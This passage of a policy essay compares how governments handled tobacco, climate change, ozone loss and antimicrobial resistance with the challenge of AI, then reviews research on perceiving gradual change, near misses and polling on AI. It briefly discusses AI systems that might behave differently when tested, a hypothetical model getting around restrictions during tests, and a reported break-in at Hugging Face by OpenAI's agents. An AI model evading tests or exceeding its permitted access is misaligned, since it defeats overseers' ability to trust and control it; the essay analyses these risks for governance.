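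Growth in greenhouse gas emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the Global Carbon Project expects carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% this year, partly because the Iran war disrupted oil supplies. But emissions from land use are rising, so it expects total carbon dioxide emissions to increase from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. That would be the highest total of any year, according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

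It is hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to the Paris Agreement. UNEP finds that climate policies have reduced emissions, but also that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. The agreement may have encouraged this growth, but solar panels would probably have become much cheaper even without it.

November's UN climate summit, COP31, exposed the weakness of making decisions by consensus. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that the summit ended without a final pact because the EU refused to endorse one that didn't mention fossil fuels, while Saudi Arabia resisted a commitment to phase them out. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for an advocacy group, mostly blame the EU. They add that countries failed to agree on guidance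 for what future pledges should contain, which may matter more for the review cycle than the pact. Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

### Why the ozone treaty came quickly

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the hole.

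CFC makers disputed the science at first, much as tobacco companies had, but they had less to lose. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which were a modest part of their business. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies also expected restrictions at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors. Few voters depended on CFCs for their jobs, and the threat of skin cancer was easy to understand.

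The treaty's design helped as well. It started with a modest goal, halving CFC production and use by the end of the century, and gave poorer countries ten extra years. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Members could later tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, by a two-thirds vote if they couldn't reach consensus. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

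The climate negotiators copied some of this, including a general convention followed by more specific agreements. But they faced a harder economic problem, because replacing every country's energy supply is a far larger task than replacing the coolant in refrigerators.

### Measuring the delays

| Harm | Early warning | First treaty with specific obligations | Delay | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
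| Tobacco | Case-control studies, 1950 | WHO convention, 2003 | 53 years | Over 1 billion smokers in 2019 |
| Climate change | Founding of the IPCC, 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 9 years | Record carbon dioxide emissions in 2026 |
| Ozone loss | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | Worldwide CFC phase-out by 2010 |

By this measure climate change had the fastest treaty, but it has the worst result because Kyoto left out most of the growth in emissions. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Counting from Exxon's first projections in 1977, Kyoto took 20 years.

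The tobacco figure makes the response look slower than it was, because national rules came much earlier and worked. *Spatial, temporal, and demographic patterns in prevalence of smoking tobacco use* finds that the share of people who smoke fell by 27.5% among men and 37.7% among women between 1990 and 2019, although almost 8 million people still died from smoking in 2019. The three cases suggest that an effective response to a slow harm usually takes decades, but can take about a decade when conditions are good. Even the 13 years before the Montreal Protocol are more than four times as long as the AI takeoff in Davidson's median case.

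### The problem with choosing famous cases

Tobacco and climate change are well-known cases because the dangers were real and the response was slow. They are good evidence that companies can fund doubt for decades and that investment makes a harmful industry harder to restrain. But they can't show how often suspected dangers turn out to be real, or how often governments respond too late.

Suppose scientists suspect 100 products of causing serious harm. The manufacturers dispute the evidence in every case, and 20 of the products turn out to be dangerous. Historians who study only those 20 will find industry denial every time, and they might conclude that denial is a sign of danger, even though the manufacturers of the 80 safe products denied the charge just as firmly.

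Some alarms have been false. In 1977 the American government proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress required a warning label instead, then dropped the label in 2000 after researchers found that the cancer arose through a process that doesn't apply to people. The manufacturers who had defended saccharin were right. Regulators' early successes are also easy to overlook, because a hazard stopped before it spreads leaves few victims and little for historians to write about.

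The surviving documents have the same bias. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages, and Supran and colleagues chose Exxon partly because it had the largest public collection of projections. Companies that investigated a danger and reported it honestly rarely have their files opened in court. To estimate how often warnings are right, researchers would have to list the hazards suspected in a past year such as 1970, without regard to what happened next, and then follow each one.

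## Lessons from antimicrobial resistance, and where the three cases differ from AI

The tobacco and oil industries delayed action by disputing the science. Hardly anyone disputes that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, yet governments have done little about it. Antimicrobial resistance therefore shows that agreement on the facts may not be enough to make governments act.

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs people use against them. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, spread to other people and often pass their resistance genes to other bacteria. Each dose may help the patient but also makes the drug very slightly less useful for everyone else.

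In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) warned about resistance just as the drug he had discovered was coming into wide use. He imagined a Mr X who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin to kill the bacteria, which become resistant. Mr X infects his wife, and she dies of pneumonia that penicillin can no longer cure. Fleming held Mr X responsible and advised anyone who used penicillin to use enough.

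Real cases are rarely so easy to trace. The bacteria that kill a patient may carry resistance that built up over decades in hospitals and farms in several countries. Fleming's advice was also incomplete. Full doses favour resistant bacteria too, including harmless gut bacteria that can pass resistance genes to dangerous ones, so even a doctor who prescribes correctly adds a little to the problem.

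### How many people resistance kills

The most thorough estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. Its 2024 study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimates that about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 (95% uncertainty interval 1.00 to 1.28 million) were "attributable" to resistance, meaning that these people would have lived if drugs had worked normally against their infections. About 4.71 million deaths (4.23 to 5.19 million) were "associated" with resistance, meaning that these people would have lived if they had not had a resistant infection.

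Suppose 2,000 people catch a resistant infection that kills 15% of them, and the treatable version would have killed 10%. Of the 300 who die, 200 would have died anyway. All 300 deaths are associated with resistance and 100 are attributable to it, although nobody can identify which deaths those 100 are.

The GRAM researchers estimated how many people died with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which infections and bacteria were responsible, how often those bacteria were resistant, and how much resistance raised the risk of death. Their 520 million records were spread very unevenly. The data for their sepsis estimates came from only 23 countries, and they used a statistical model to estimate the rest. The results could be too low in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries,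 which found that resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had estimated.

Deaths associated with resistance rose only slightly between 1990 and 2019, from 4.78 to 4.94 million a year, but the total doesn't reflect how much resistance grew. According to GRAM, the growing share of infections that were resistant would have added 675,000 deaths a year by itself, and a larger and older population would have added about 2.5 million. A fall in the death rate from sepsis prevented about 3.1 million deaths, mostly among young children.

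The project forecasts 39 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050, with an interval of 33 to 46 million. Annual deaths would rise to 1.91 million in 2050, mainly because the population will be larger and older. For a person of any given age, the average risk of dying from resistance is forecast to fall slightly. A 2016 review forecast 10 million deaths a year by 2050, which helped get politicians' attention but also drew scientific criticism.

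### Gaps in surveillance

The WHO launched its global surveillance system in 2015, seventy years after Fleming's lecture. According to the WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), the number of countries reporting rose from 25 in 2016 to 104 in 2023, and about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. But 48% of countries reported nothing that year, and fewer than half of those that did report had all the components the WHO recommends for a reliable national system, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025).

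Countries with less surveillance report more resistance (a correlation of −0.74). This may be partly because of which patients they test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 infections are resistant. A hospital that tests everyone will find resistance in 10% of cases. A hospital that tests only patients whose first antibiotic failed might test 90 resistant infections and 90 others, and find resistance in 50%. But resistance may also be more common where laboratories are scarce, because doctors there have to guess which drug to use. The WHO thinks both explanations may be true, but they can't yet be separated with the available data.

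### Two measures that changed incentives

Farmers used to mix low doses of antibiotics into feed because it made healthy animals grow faster. In 1969 a British government committee recommended ending this practice for drugs that were important in human medicine. The EU later banned several such drugs as growth promoters, and a ban on the last four took effect on January 1, 2006 (AVMA, 2006).

The ban came 37 years after the British recommendation, but it was still easier than most measures against resistance. No sick animal went without treatment, and all farmers in the EU had to follow the same rule, so none lost business to an EU competitor under looser rules. The ban also left a large gap, since farmers could still use antibiotics in feed for veterinary purposes, including preventing disease. The EU did not prohibit routine preventive use until 2022.

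Doctors should save new antibiotics for patients whom older drugs can't help, but then the company that developed them sells very little. If a course costs £2,000 and only 1,000 patients a year need it, the company earns £2 million a year. It could earn £100 million by selling 50,000 courses, but bacteria would become resistant to the drug much sooner.

England's health service has therefore started paying for some antibiotics by subscription. It pays the company a fixed annual fee based on the drug's value to the health service, regardless of how many patients take it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British members of parliament, praises this scheme but criticises the government's wider record. The government spent over £560 million on resistance in four years and reduced antibiotic use in animals, but made very little progress in reducing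 resistant infections in people. Its next five-year plan set less ambitious targets.

### The 2024 targets and what followed

In September 2024, governments at the UN General Assembly approved a legally non-binding political declaration on antimicrobial resistance. According to WOAH's *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), they aimed to cut the 4.95 million yearly deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030. They also wanted at least 60% of countries to have funded national plans by then, and called for $100 million to help start this.

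It may be hard to tell whether governments have met the first target. A 10% cut is about 500,000 deaths, roughly the margin of error in GRAM's estimate for 2019. Deaths had already fallen by about 5% between 2019 and 2021, when other infectious diseases became less common during the pandemic. Governments could therefore meet or miss the target for reasons that have little to do with their policies.

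Progress on funding is easier to measure. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the 183 countries in a WHO survey now have a national plan, compared with about four in ten in 2017. But only 42 of the 183, or 23%, have funded, implemented and monitored their plans. Even that figure may be too high, because *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a draft agreement that put the share of plans with adequate funding at only about 10%.

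An independent scientific panel also took seven years to go from recommendation to launch. The Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)* reports that a UN advisory group recommended the panel in 2019 and that the 2024 declaration invited four international agencies to create it in 2025. The agencies launched it in December 2026 at a ministerial conference in Nigeria. CIDRAP's *New AMR scientific panel aims to turn evidence into action* says it will have 30 experts in fields from human medicine to farming and economics. The EU has pledged €2.5 million over three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026).

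Global Strategy Lab (2025) noted that a draft design gave the decisions to the experts and involved governments less directly than an earlier version had. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which is slow and can weaken the wording but makes the conclusions harder for them to disown. The new panel may be quicker and more independent, but easier for governments to ignore.

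### Why agreement produced so little

allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Ghebreyesus, said before the Nigerian conference that the challenge was no longer simply to recognise the threat. Nearly half of all countries were still not reporting data in 2023, so we can't simply conclude that good monitoring failed. But for decades governments have known enough to act.

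One difficulty is that the victims are hard to see. Families of people who die of resistant infections usually hear that the cause was pneumonia or sepsis, so they have little reason to campaign about resistance. A WHO official quoted by The Straits Times contrasts resistance with COVID-19, which was "very visible".

It is just as hard to identify who is responsible for deaths from antibiotic resistance. No court could hold a single patient or doctor responsible, because each contributes so little to the total. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) estimates that using 10% fewer antibiotics would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance each year. People take roughly 40 billion daily doses a year, so that is about one fewer death for every 100,000 doses avoided.

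Those who limit antibiotic use also bear the risks of doing so. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an antibiotic might miss a serious infection and get the blame, while the benefit goes to strangers, perhaps years later. A country that restricts antibiotics still imports resistant bacteria from countries that don't.

There is also disagreement about how much people should limit their use of antibiotics. The 38,000 deaths are only 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease, and the estimate relies on comparisons between countries, which can't establish cause and effect. The United Nations declaration acknowledges that lack of access to antimicrobials and tests kills more people than resistance does. In a poor country with few doctors, strict limits on antibiotics might do more harm than good.

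The cost of restraint probably matters more than the anonymity of the victims. The people the EU's feed ban protected were as anonymous as other victims of resistance, but the ban passed because it cost farmers relatively little and applied to all of them.

### Tobacco, climate, resistance and AI compared

| | Tobacco | Climate change | Resistance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades from first cigarette to cancer | Decades to centuries | Often years for one drug, decades overall | Months between leading models |
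| Visibility of victims | Patients are visible, but the cause is statistical | Disasters are visible, but warming's share is an estimate | Very low | High for fraud, very low for gradual disempowerment |
| Number of producers | A few large companies | Many companies, billions of energy users | Few developers of new drugs, millions of prescribers and farmers | A few frontier developers, many makers and users of cheaper models |
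| Reversibility | Quitting lowers the risk | Very slow | Partial and unreliable | High for an online service, low for a downloaded model, none for extinction |
| Benefits to users | Small | Very large | Sometimes life-saving | Large and growing |
| What triggered binding rules | Medical evidence, then lawsuits | Scientific assessments and a treaty process | Scientific advice on animal feed; no global treaty | First laws came before any catastrophe |

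In the first three cases, governments did best when one rule applied to every competitor, as with cigarette taxes and the feed ban. They did much worse when they relied on millions of people or nearly 200 countries to hold back voluntarily. This is an argument for regulating frontier developers while there are few of them. It's much less helpful for cheap models that anyone can download, because the number of people to regulate is closer to the number who take antibiotics.

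The history of antimicrobial resistance also partly supports investing in resilience. Vaccines, clean water and better care save people from infections whether or not the bacteria are resistant, and they work without anyone knowing who caused the resistance. Similarly, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack without knowing which AI model the attacker used. But the health improvements also kept the death toll steady while resistance grew, so a society that becomes more resilient still needs to track the underlying danger.

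Monitoring is more useful if governments decide in advance how they will respond to the results. Nothing happens to a country that tells the WHO it has no funded plan, just as countries face no penalty for missing a Paris target. AI monitoring should also cover ordinary use, since collecting only the worst incidents would bias the data in the same way as testing only a hospital's sickest patients.

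AI is easier to govern than antibiotics in some ways. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it and fix a fault for every user within days, while nobody can recall a resistant bacterium. AI is more like antibiotics once people have downloaded a model.

The difference in speed is much less favourable. The resistance panel launched seven years after it was recommended, more than twice as long as the whole AI takeoff in Davidson's median case. Institutions for AI would have to exist already or start work before governments had agreed on every detail of their design.

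The possibility of sudden catastrophe is an even bigger difference. One cigarette, tonne of carbon dioxide or dose of penicillin does very little damage, so researchers can count the victims and governments can tighten the rules as the evidence improves. Many people are harmed in the meantime, but most survive to benefit from the better rules. A single AI system or AI-assisted attack might kill millions of people with no smaller disasters beforehand. The contrast isn't absolute, since warming could push parts of the climate past a tipping point, and Fletcher notes that scientists worry about a pandemic caused by a resistant pathogen.

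Bacteria also can't recognise a laboratory test and behave differently during it. The influence-seeking AI systems that Christiano describes might, so a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety. A health ministry can wait until 10% of infections resist a drug before changing its advice to doctors, but a government worried about an AI takeover has no such percentage to watch and would have to act on tests, near misses and other indirect signs.

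## Experiments on how people notice gradual change and near misses

In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to escape from slowly heated water, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in it. People who write about slow dangers often compare the public to a frog that stays in the water because no single moment feels hot enough to make it jump, but that story is false. Whether people notice gradual change is a separate question, which psychologists have tested.

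### The lake that stopped freezing

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 799 Americans, recruited online, who were told about a fictional town known for cold winters and ice skating. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town.

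Among the 766 people who passed the attention checks, the average rating was 7.5 in the lake group and 6.6 in the temperature group. This is a modest difference of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the lake group would give the higher rating roughly six times in ten. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the temperature group had seen any temperatures.

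To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave both graphs an equally strong trend. They generated lake records in which the chance of freezing fell steadily, then built temperature records with the same correlation with the year. The 18 pairs ranged from a barely visible trend (a correlation of 0.1) to an obvious one (0.7), and the lake graphs had more effect throughout.

Follow-up experiments tested other explanations. The gap remained when the temperature graph included a trend line, so people weren't simply failing to spot the warming. The effect was slightly larger with real records from five lakes. To test whether people were just reacting to sadness about the skating, the researchers relabelled some lake graphs "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". These more neutral labels made a difference only when the trend was unclear.

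Liu and colleagues think an illusion of sudden change explains part of the effect. In another experiment, 73% of people who saw a graph of lake freezing thought it contained a point of pronounced change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither graph contained one. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a reader can put a few warm winters down to ordinary variation. But when a lake goes from freezing in most years to freezing in hardly any, the change looks sudden. A statistical model designed to detect sudden changes made the same mistake, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the illusion.

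The experiments took about two minutes and measured opinions. They didn't test whether anyone would pay more tax or change their vote, or whether the effect would last until the following week.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 to work out what people compare the weather with. They measured how often people in each American county mentioned the weather each week, and how this depended on the county's temperatures in earlier years.

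Unusual temperatures made people post more about the weather, but the effect faded with repetition. After about five years of unusually cold weather at the same time of year, people no longer posted more than usual about it. They seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the more recent of those years.

To test whether people had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Even after five to ten years, extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy.

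A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the one four years earlier. The weather will always seem 0.2°C warmer than normal, whether the warming has lasted ten years or a hundred. Moore and colleagues combined their estimated baseline with climate projections for a high-emissions future and found that, on average, a quarter of the years this century would still seem cooler than expected.

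People who judge this way notice how fast things are changing but lose track of how much they have changed in total. That makes the comparison with AI less discouraging, because AI changes much faster than the climate. ChatGPT is only about four years old. But people may also revise their expectations much faster for a product they use every day, and the Twitter data can't be used to estimate how fast. Moore and colleagues add that people may keep noticing storms and wildfires even when they don't notice changes in average temperature. Similarly, people might remember an AI-assisted cyberattack for years but hardly notice their employer handing more decisions to AI each month.

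### Near misses that feel like successes

People often find near misses reassuring, even though a near miss ought to be harder to ignore than a slow trend. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success.

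In a later experiment, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but one group also got a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Failure felt less dangerous to them, though they hadn't necessarily concluded that it was less likely.

A lucky escape can be evidence of safety, but it is usually weak evidence, for the same reason that we can infer little about the level of risk from years without a catastrophe. People who feel much safer after a single escape are giving it too much weight.

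In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied the same problem with natural disasters. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that professional risk experts also became less cautious.

How people interpret a near miss affects how they respond to later risks. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner might decide that the house is in a safe place, or that only the tree saved it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. People who hear how close an event came to causing harm are more likely to prepare for the next one.

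Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which then missed them. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reviews studies of farmers, which have conflicting results on whether a near miss makes people more or less careful.

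### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Organisations can have the same near miss again and again. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket because its rubber O-ring seals had failed in the cold. NASA already knew that O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights.

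In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to accept this damage to the seals, even though the design didn't allow for any. When engineers first found damage, they studied it, decided that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved more flights. Slightly worse damage then looked like a small extension of what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of the people involved thought they were following the rules, which is more worrying than if the managers had been reckless.

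The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They couldn't prove that cold was the problem, partly because seals had been damaged on warm days too, and their managers overruled them. The commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or colder had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. The warning was fairly clear, but only to someone who compared the near misses with the uneventful flights.

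An AI company could normalise deviance in a similar way. Suppose a model gets around a minor restriction during a test and does no harm. The company records this as expected behaviour, so when the next model gets around a slightly more important restriction, that seems expected too. Pressure to meet a release date would make it more tempting to see it that way. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had complained about poor monitoring during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. That is evidence of schedule pressure, but to show normalisation we would need a record of earlier warning signs that the company had come to accept.

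### The Hugging Face message tests

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also gave researchers a chance to test whether a real incident persuades people more than a prediction does. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which people used a dial to record their reactions while listening to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers one round in late July and another in August, each with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

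The July message cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The finding is plausible but weak. The published summary doesn't give the sponsor, the number of participants, the size of the effect or any comparison group. Engagious also changed other parts of the message between rounds. For instance, the August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made people less suspicious. It's also unclear whether the same people took part in both rounds, so we can't say that the incident persuaded anyone whom the executives had failed to persuade.

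The July participants supported all six safety policies that Engagious tested, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A frightening incident may therefore change people's beliefs about AI more than it changes which rules they would accept.

A vivid account can also persuade people of the wrong explanation. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* argues that the break-in resulted from a chain of poor human decisions, not from a rogue AI. Higgins (2026) complains in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that commentators accepted the industry's account before enough facts had come out. The explanation people accept affects which rules they want. Someone who blames the model might ask for an emergency off switch, while someone who blames the company might ask for better supervision of its tests.

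### Whether AI makes people give up sooner

The boiling frog comparison also appears in research on whether AI weakens people's own abilities. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, who worked on the lake experiments, helped run them. The researchers gave some participants a chatbot that already had the answers to a series of fraction or reading problems, then took it away without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

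| Trial | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overestimates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but those with a chatbot could easily pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. The second trial instead screened people with a test taken before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

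How people used the chatbot may matter more than whether they had it. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

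Liu and colleagues compare the possible long-term effect to a boiling frog, because each request for help seems harmless while the losses add up. Their trials can't show this, since they lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Some of the gap may also come from practice, since the people without AI had just had more of it.

One of their explanations resembles the moving baseline for weather. Someone who gets used to instant answers may find ordinary work unusually slow and ask for help again. The trials didn't test whether people noticed any decline in themselves. In the July focus groups, the argument that AI makes people dumber failed to persuade participants because those who used AI didn't think it was happening to them. They could be right, but people who had gradually become less persistent might well say the same.

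### From individuals to companies and legislatures

Expertise doesn't seem enough to prevent these mistakes, since NASA staff took part in the near-miss experiments alongside students. But organisations have tools that individuals lack, such as written records of what they considered normal, which they can check later. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, compared most countries' emissions with their 1990 level, and that baseline didn't change as people got used to warm winters.

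Some evidence concerns companies directly. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines ignored too many of the less obvious near misses, according to Newswise. In its account of the study, Georgetown McDonough School of Business explains that success can make organisations stick to their routines and search less for improvements. But in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen reports that NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency.

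The findings are harder to apply to legislatures. A politician who notices a danger still has to deal with lobbyists, voters and the cost of acting. Governments agree that antimicrobial resistance is dangerous, for example, but have done little about it. But public attention matters, because it helps create the brief periods in which new laws can pass. If people get used to AI incidents within months, such a period could end before anyone has drafted a bill.

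### Either-or indicators for AI

An AI version of the lake graph would replace a rising score with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a publicly downloadable model can build a working attack on a major web browser. Such a model can already do this for recent versions of Firefox.

The lake experiments are an imperfect guide to how people would react to such an indicator. A lake can freeze one year and not the next, so the graph showed a pattern across eighty yes-or-no answers. An AI capability usually arrives once and stays, so its graph would show a single change from no to yes. A closer equivalent would be whether any frontier developer had a serious incident in a given month. A rise from two such months a year to ten would be easy to see, but it could also mean that companies had started reporting more honestly.

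Any threshold can also mislead. Suppose models' success rate on a dangerous task rises by five percentage points every three months, from 30% to 70% over two years, and an official warning begins at 50%. There is no warning for the first year, which may reassure people in much the same way as a near miss. The warning then begins, although the step from 45% to 50% was no bigger than any other. A company would also have a reason to keep its test results just below the threshold.

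Liu and colleagues recommend showing either-or graphs alongside the continuous data where possible. For AI, that would mean publishing the success rate as well as the warning, and choosing the threshold before anyone knew the results. The illusion of a sudden change is a fault in a graph meant to describe progress, but it is less of a problem in a safety rule, which has to take effect at a particular point even if the danger has been growing steadily.

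## Surveys, forecasts and the building of public agreement

An official warning threshold for AI is useful only if people agree beforehand what crossing it would mean. A disaster can produce agreement by itself. After a reactor melts down, everyone knows that something went wrong and knows that everyone else knows it, so a politician who wants stricter rules doesn't have to prove there is a problem. In a gradual takeoff, however, two well-informed people can watch the same test scores rise for years and disagree about whether they show useful software or an approaching catastrophe. Such disagreement makes pacing especially difficult, because a company or country that slows down needs to believe that others see the danger too.

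Societal epistemics means the institutions and habits a society uses to work out what is true and reach agreement. Researchers measure what AI can do and whom it harms, experts interpret the results, journalists and teachers (and now chatbots) pass them on, and voters and legislatures decide whether to act. The process can fail at any stage. Tobacco companies corrupted the interpretation of evidence. Governments received the evidence on antimicrobial resistance but did little about it. The American public is already worried about AI but has not yet agreed on what to do.

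### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, almost the same as a year earlier. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the ratio of concerned to excited was only about two to one in 2021. He compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and in all five more people were negative than positive.

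Views about speed have also been stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

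*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. Of those surveyed, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% wanted more regulation.

The most dramatic figure comes from a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Roser. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of respondents said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A person who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, so the result doesn't mean that 73% think extinction is likely.

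People in other countries are less pessimistic, at least on some questions. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. But *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality in another 37-country survey.

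### How much depends on the question

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Quoted separately, the two figures could support opposite claims about whether Americans want to stop AI.

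The institute recruited its respondents through panels that anyone can join. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. The large majorities for AI safety rules probably reflect real opinion, since polls with better samples also find support, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

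Many people also answer questions they have hardly thought about. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results and 11% opposed it. Nobody was recorded as unsure. But when the pollsters asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and allowed them to say they didn't know, 56% chose that answer. Support for testing is broad, but much of it may be shallow enough for a well-funded campaign to change.

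### Concern at the ballot box

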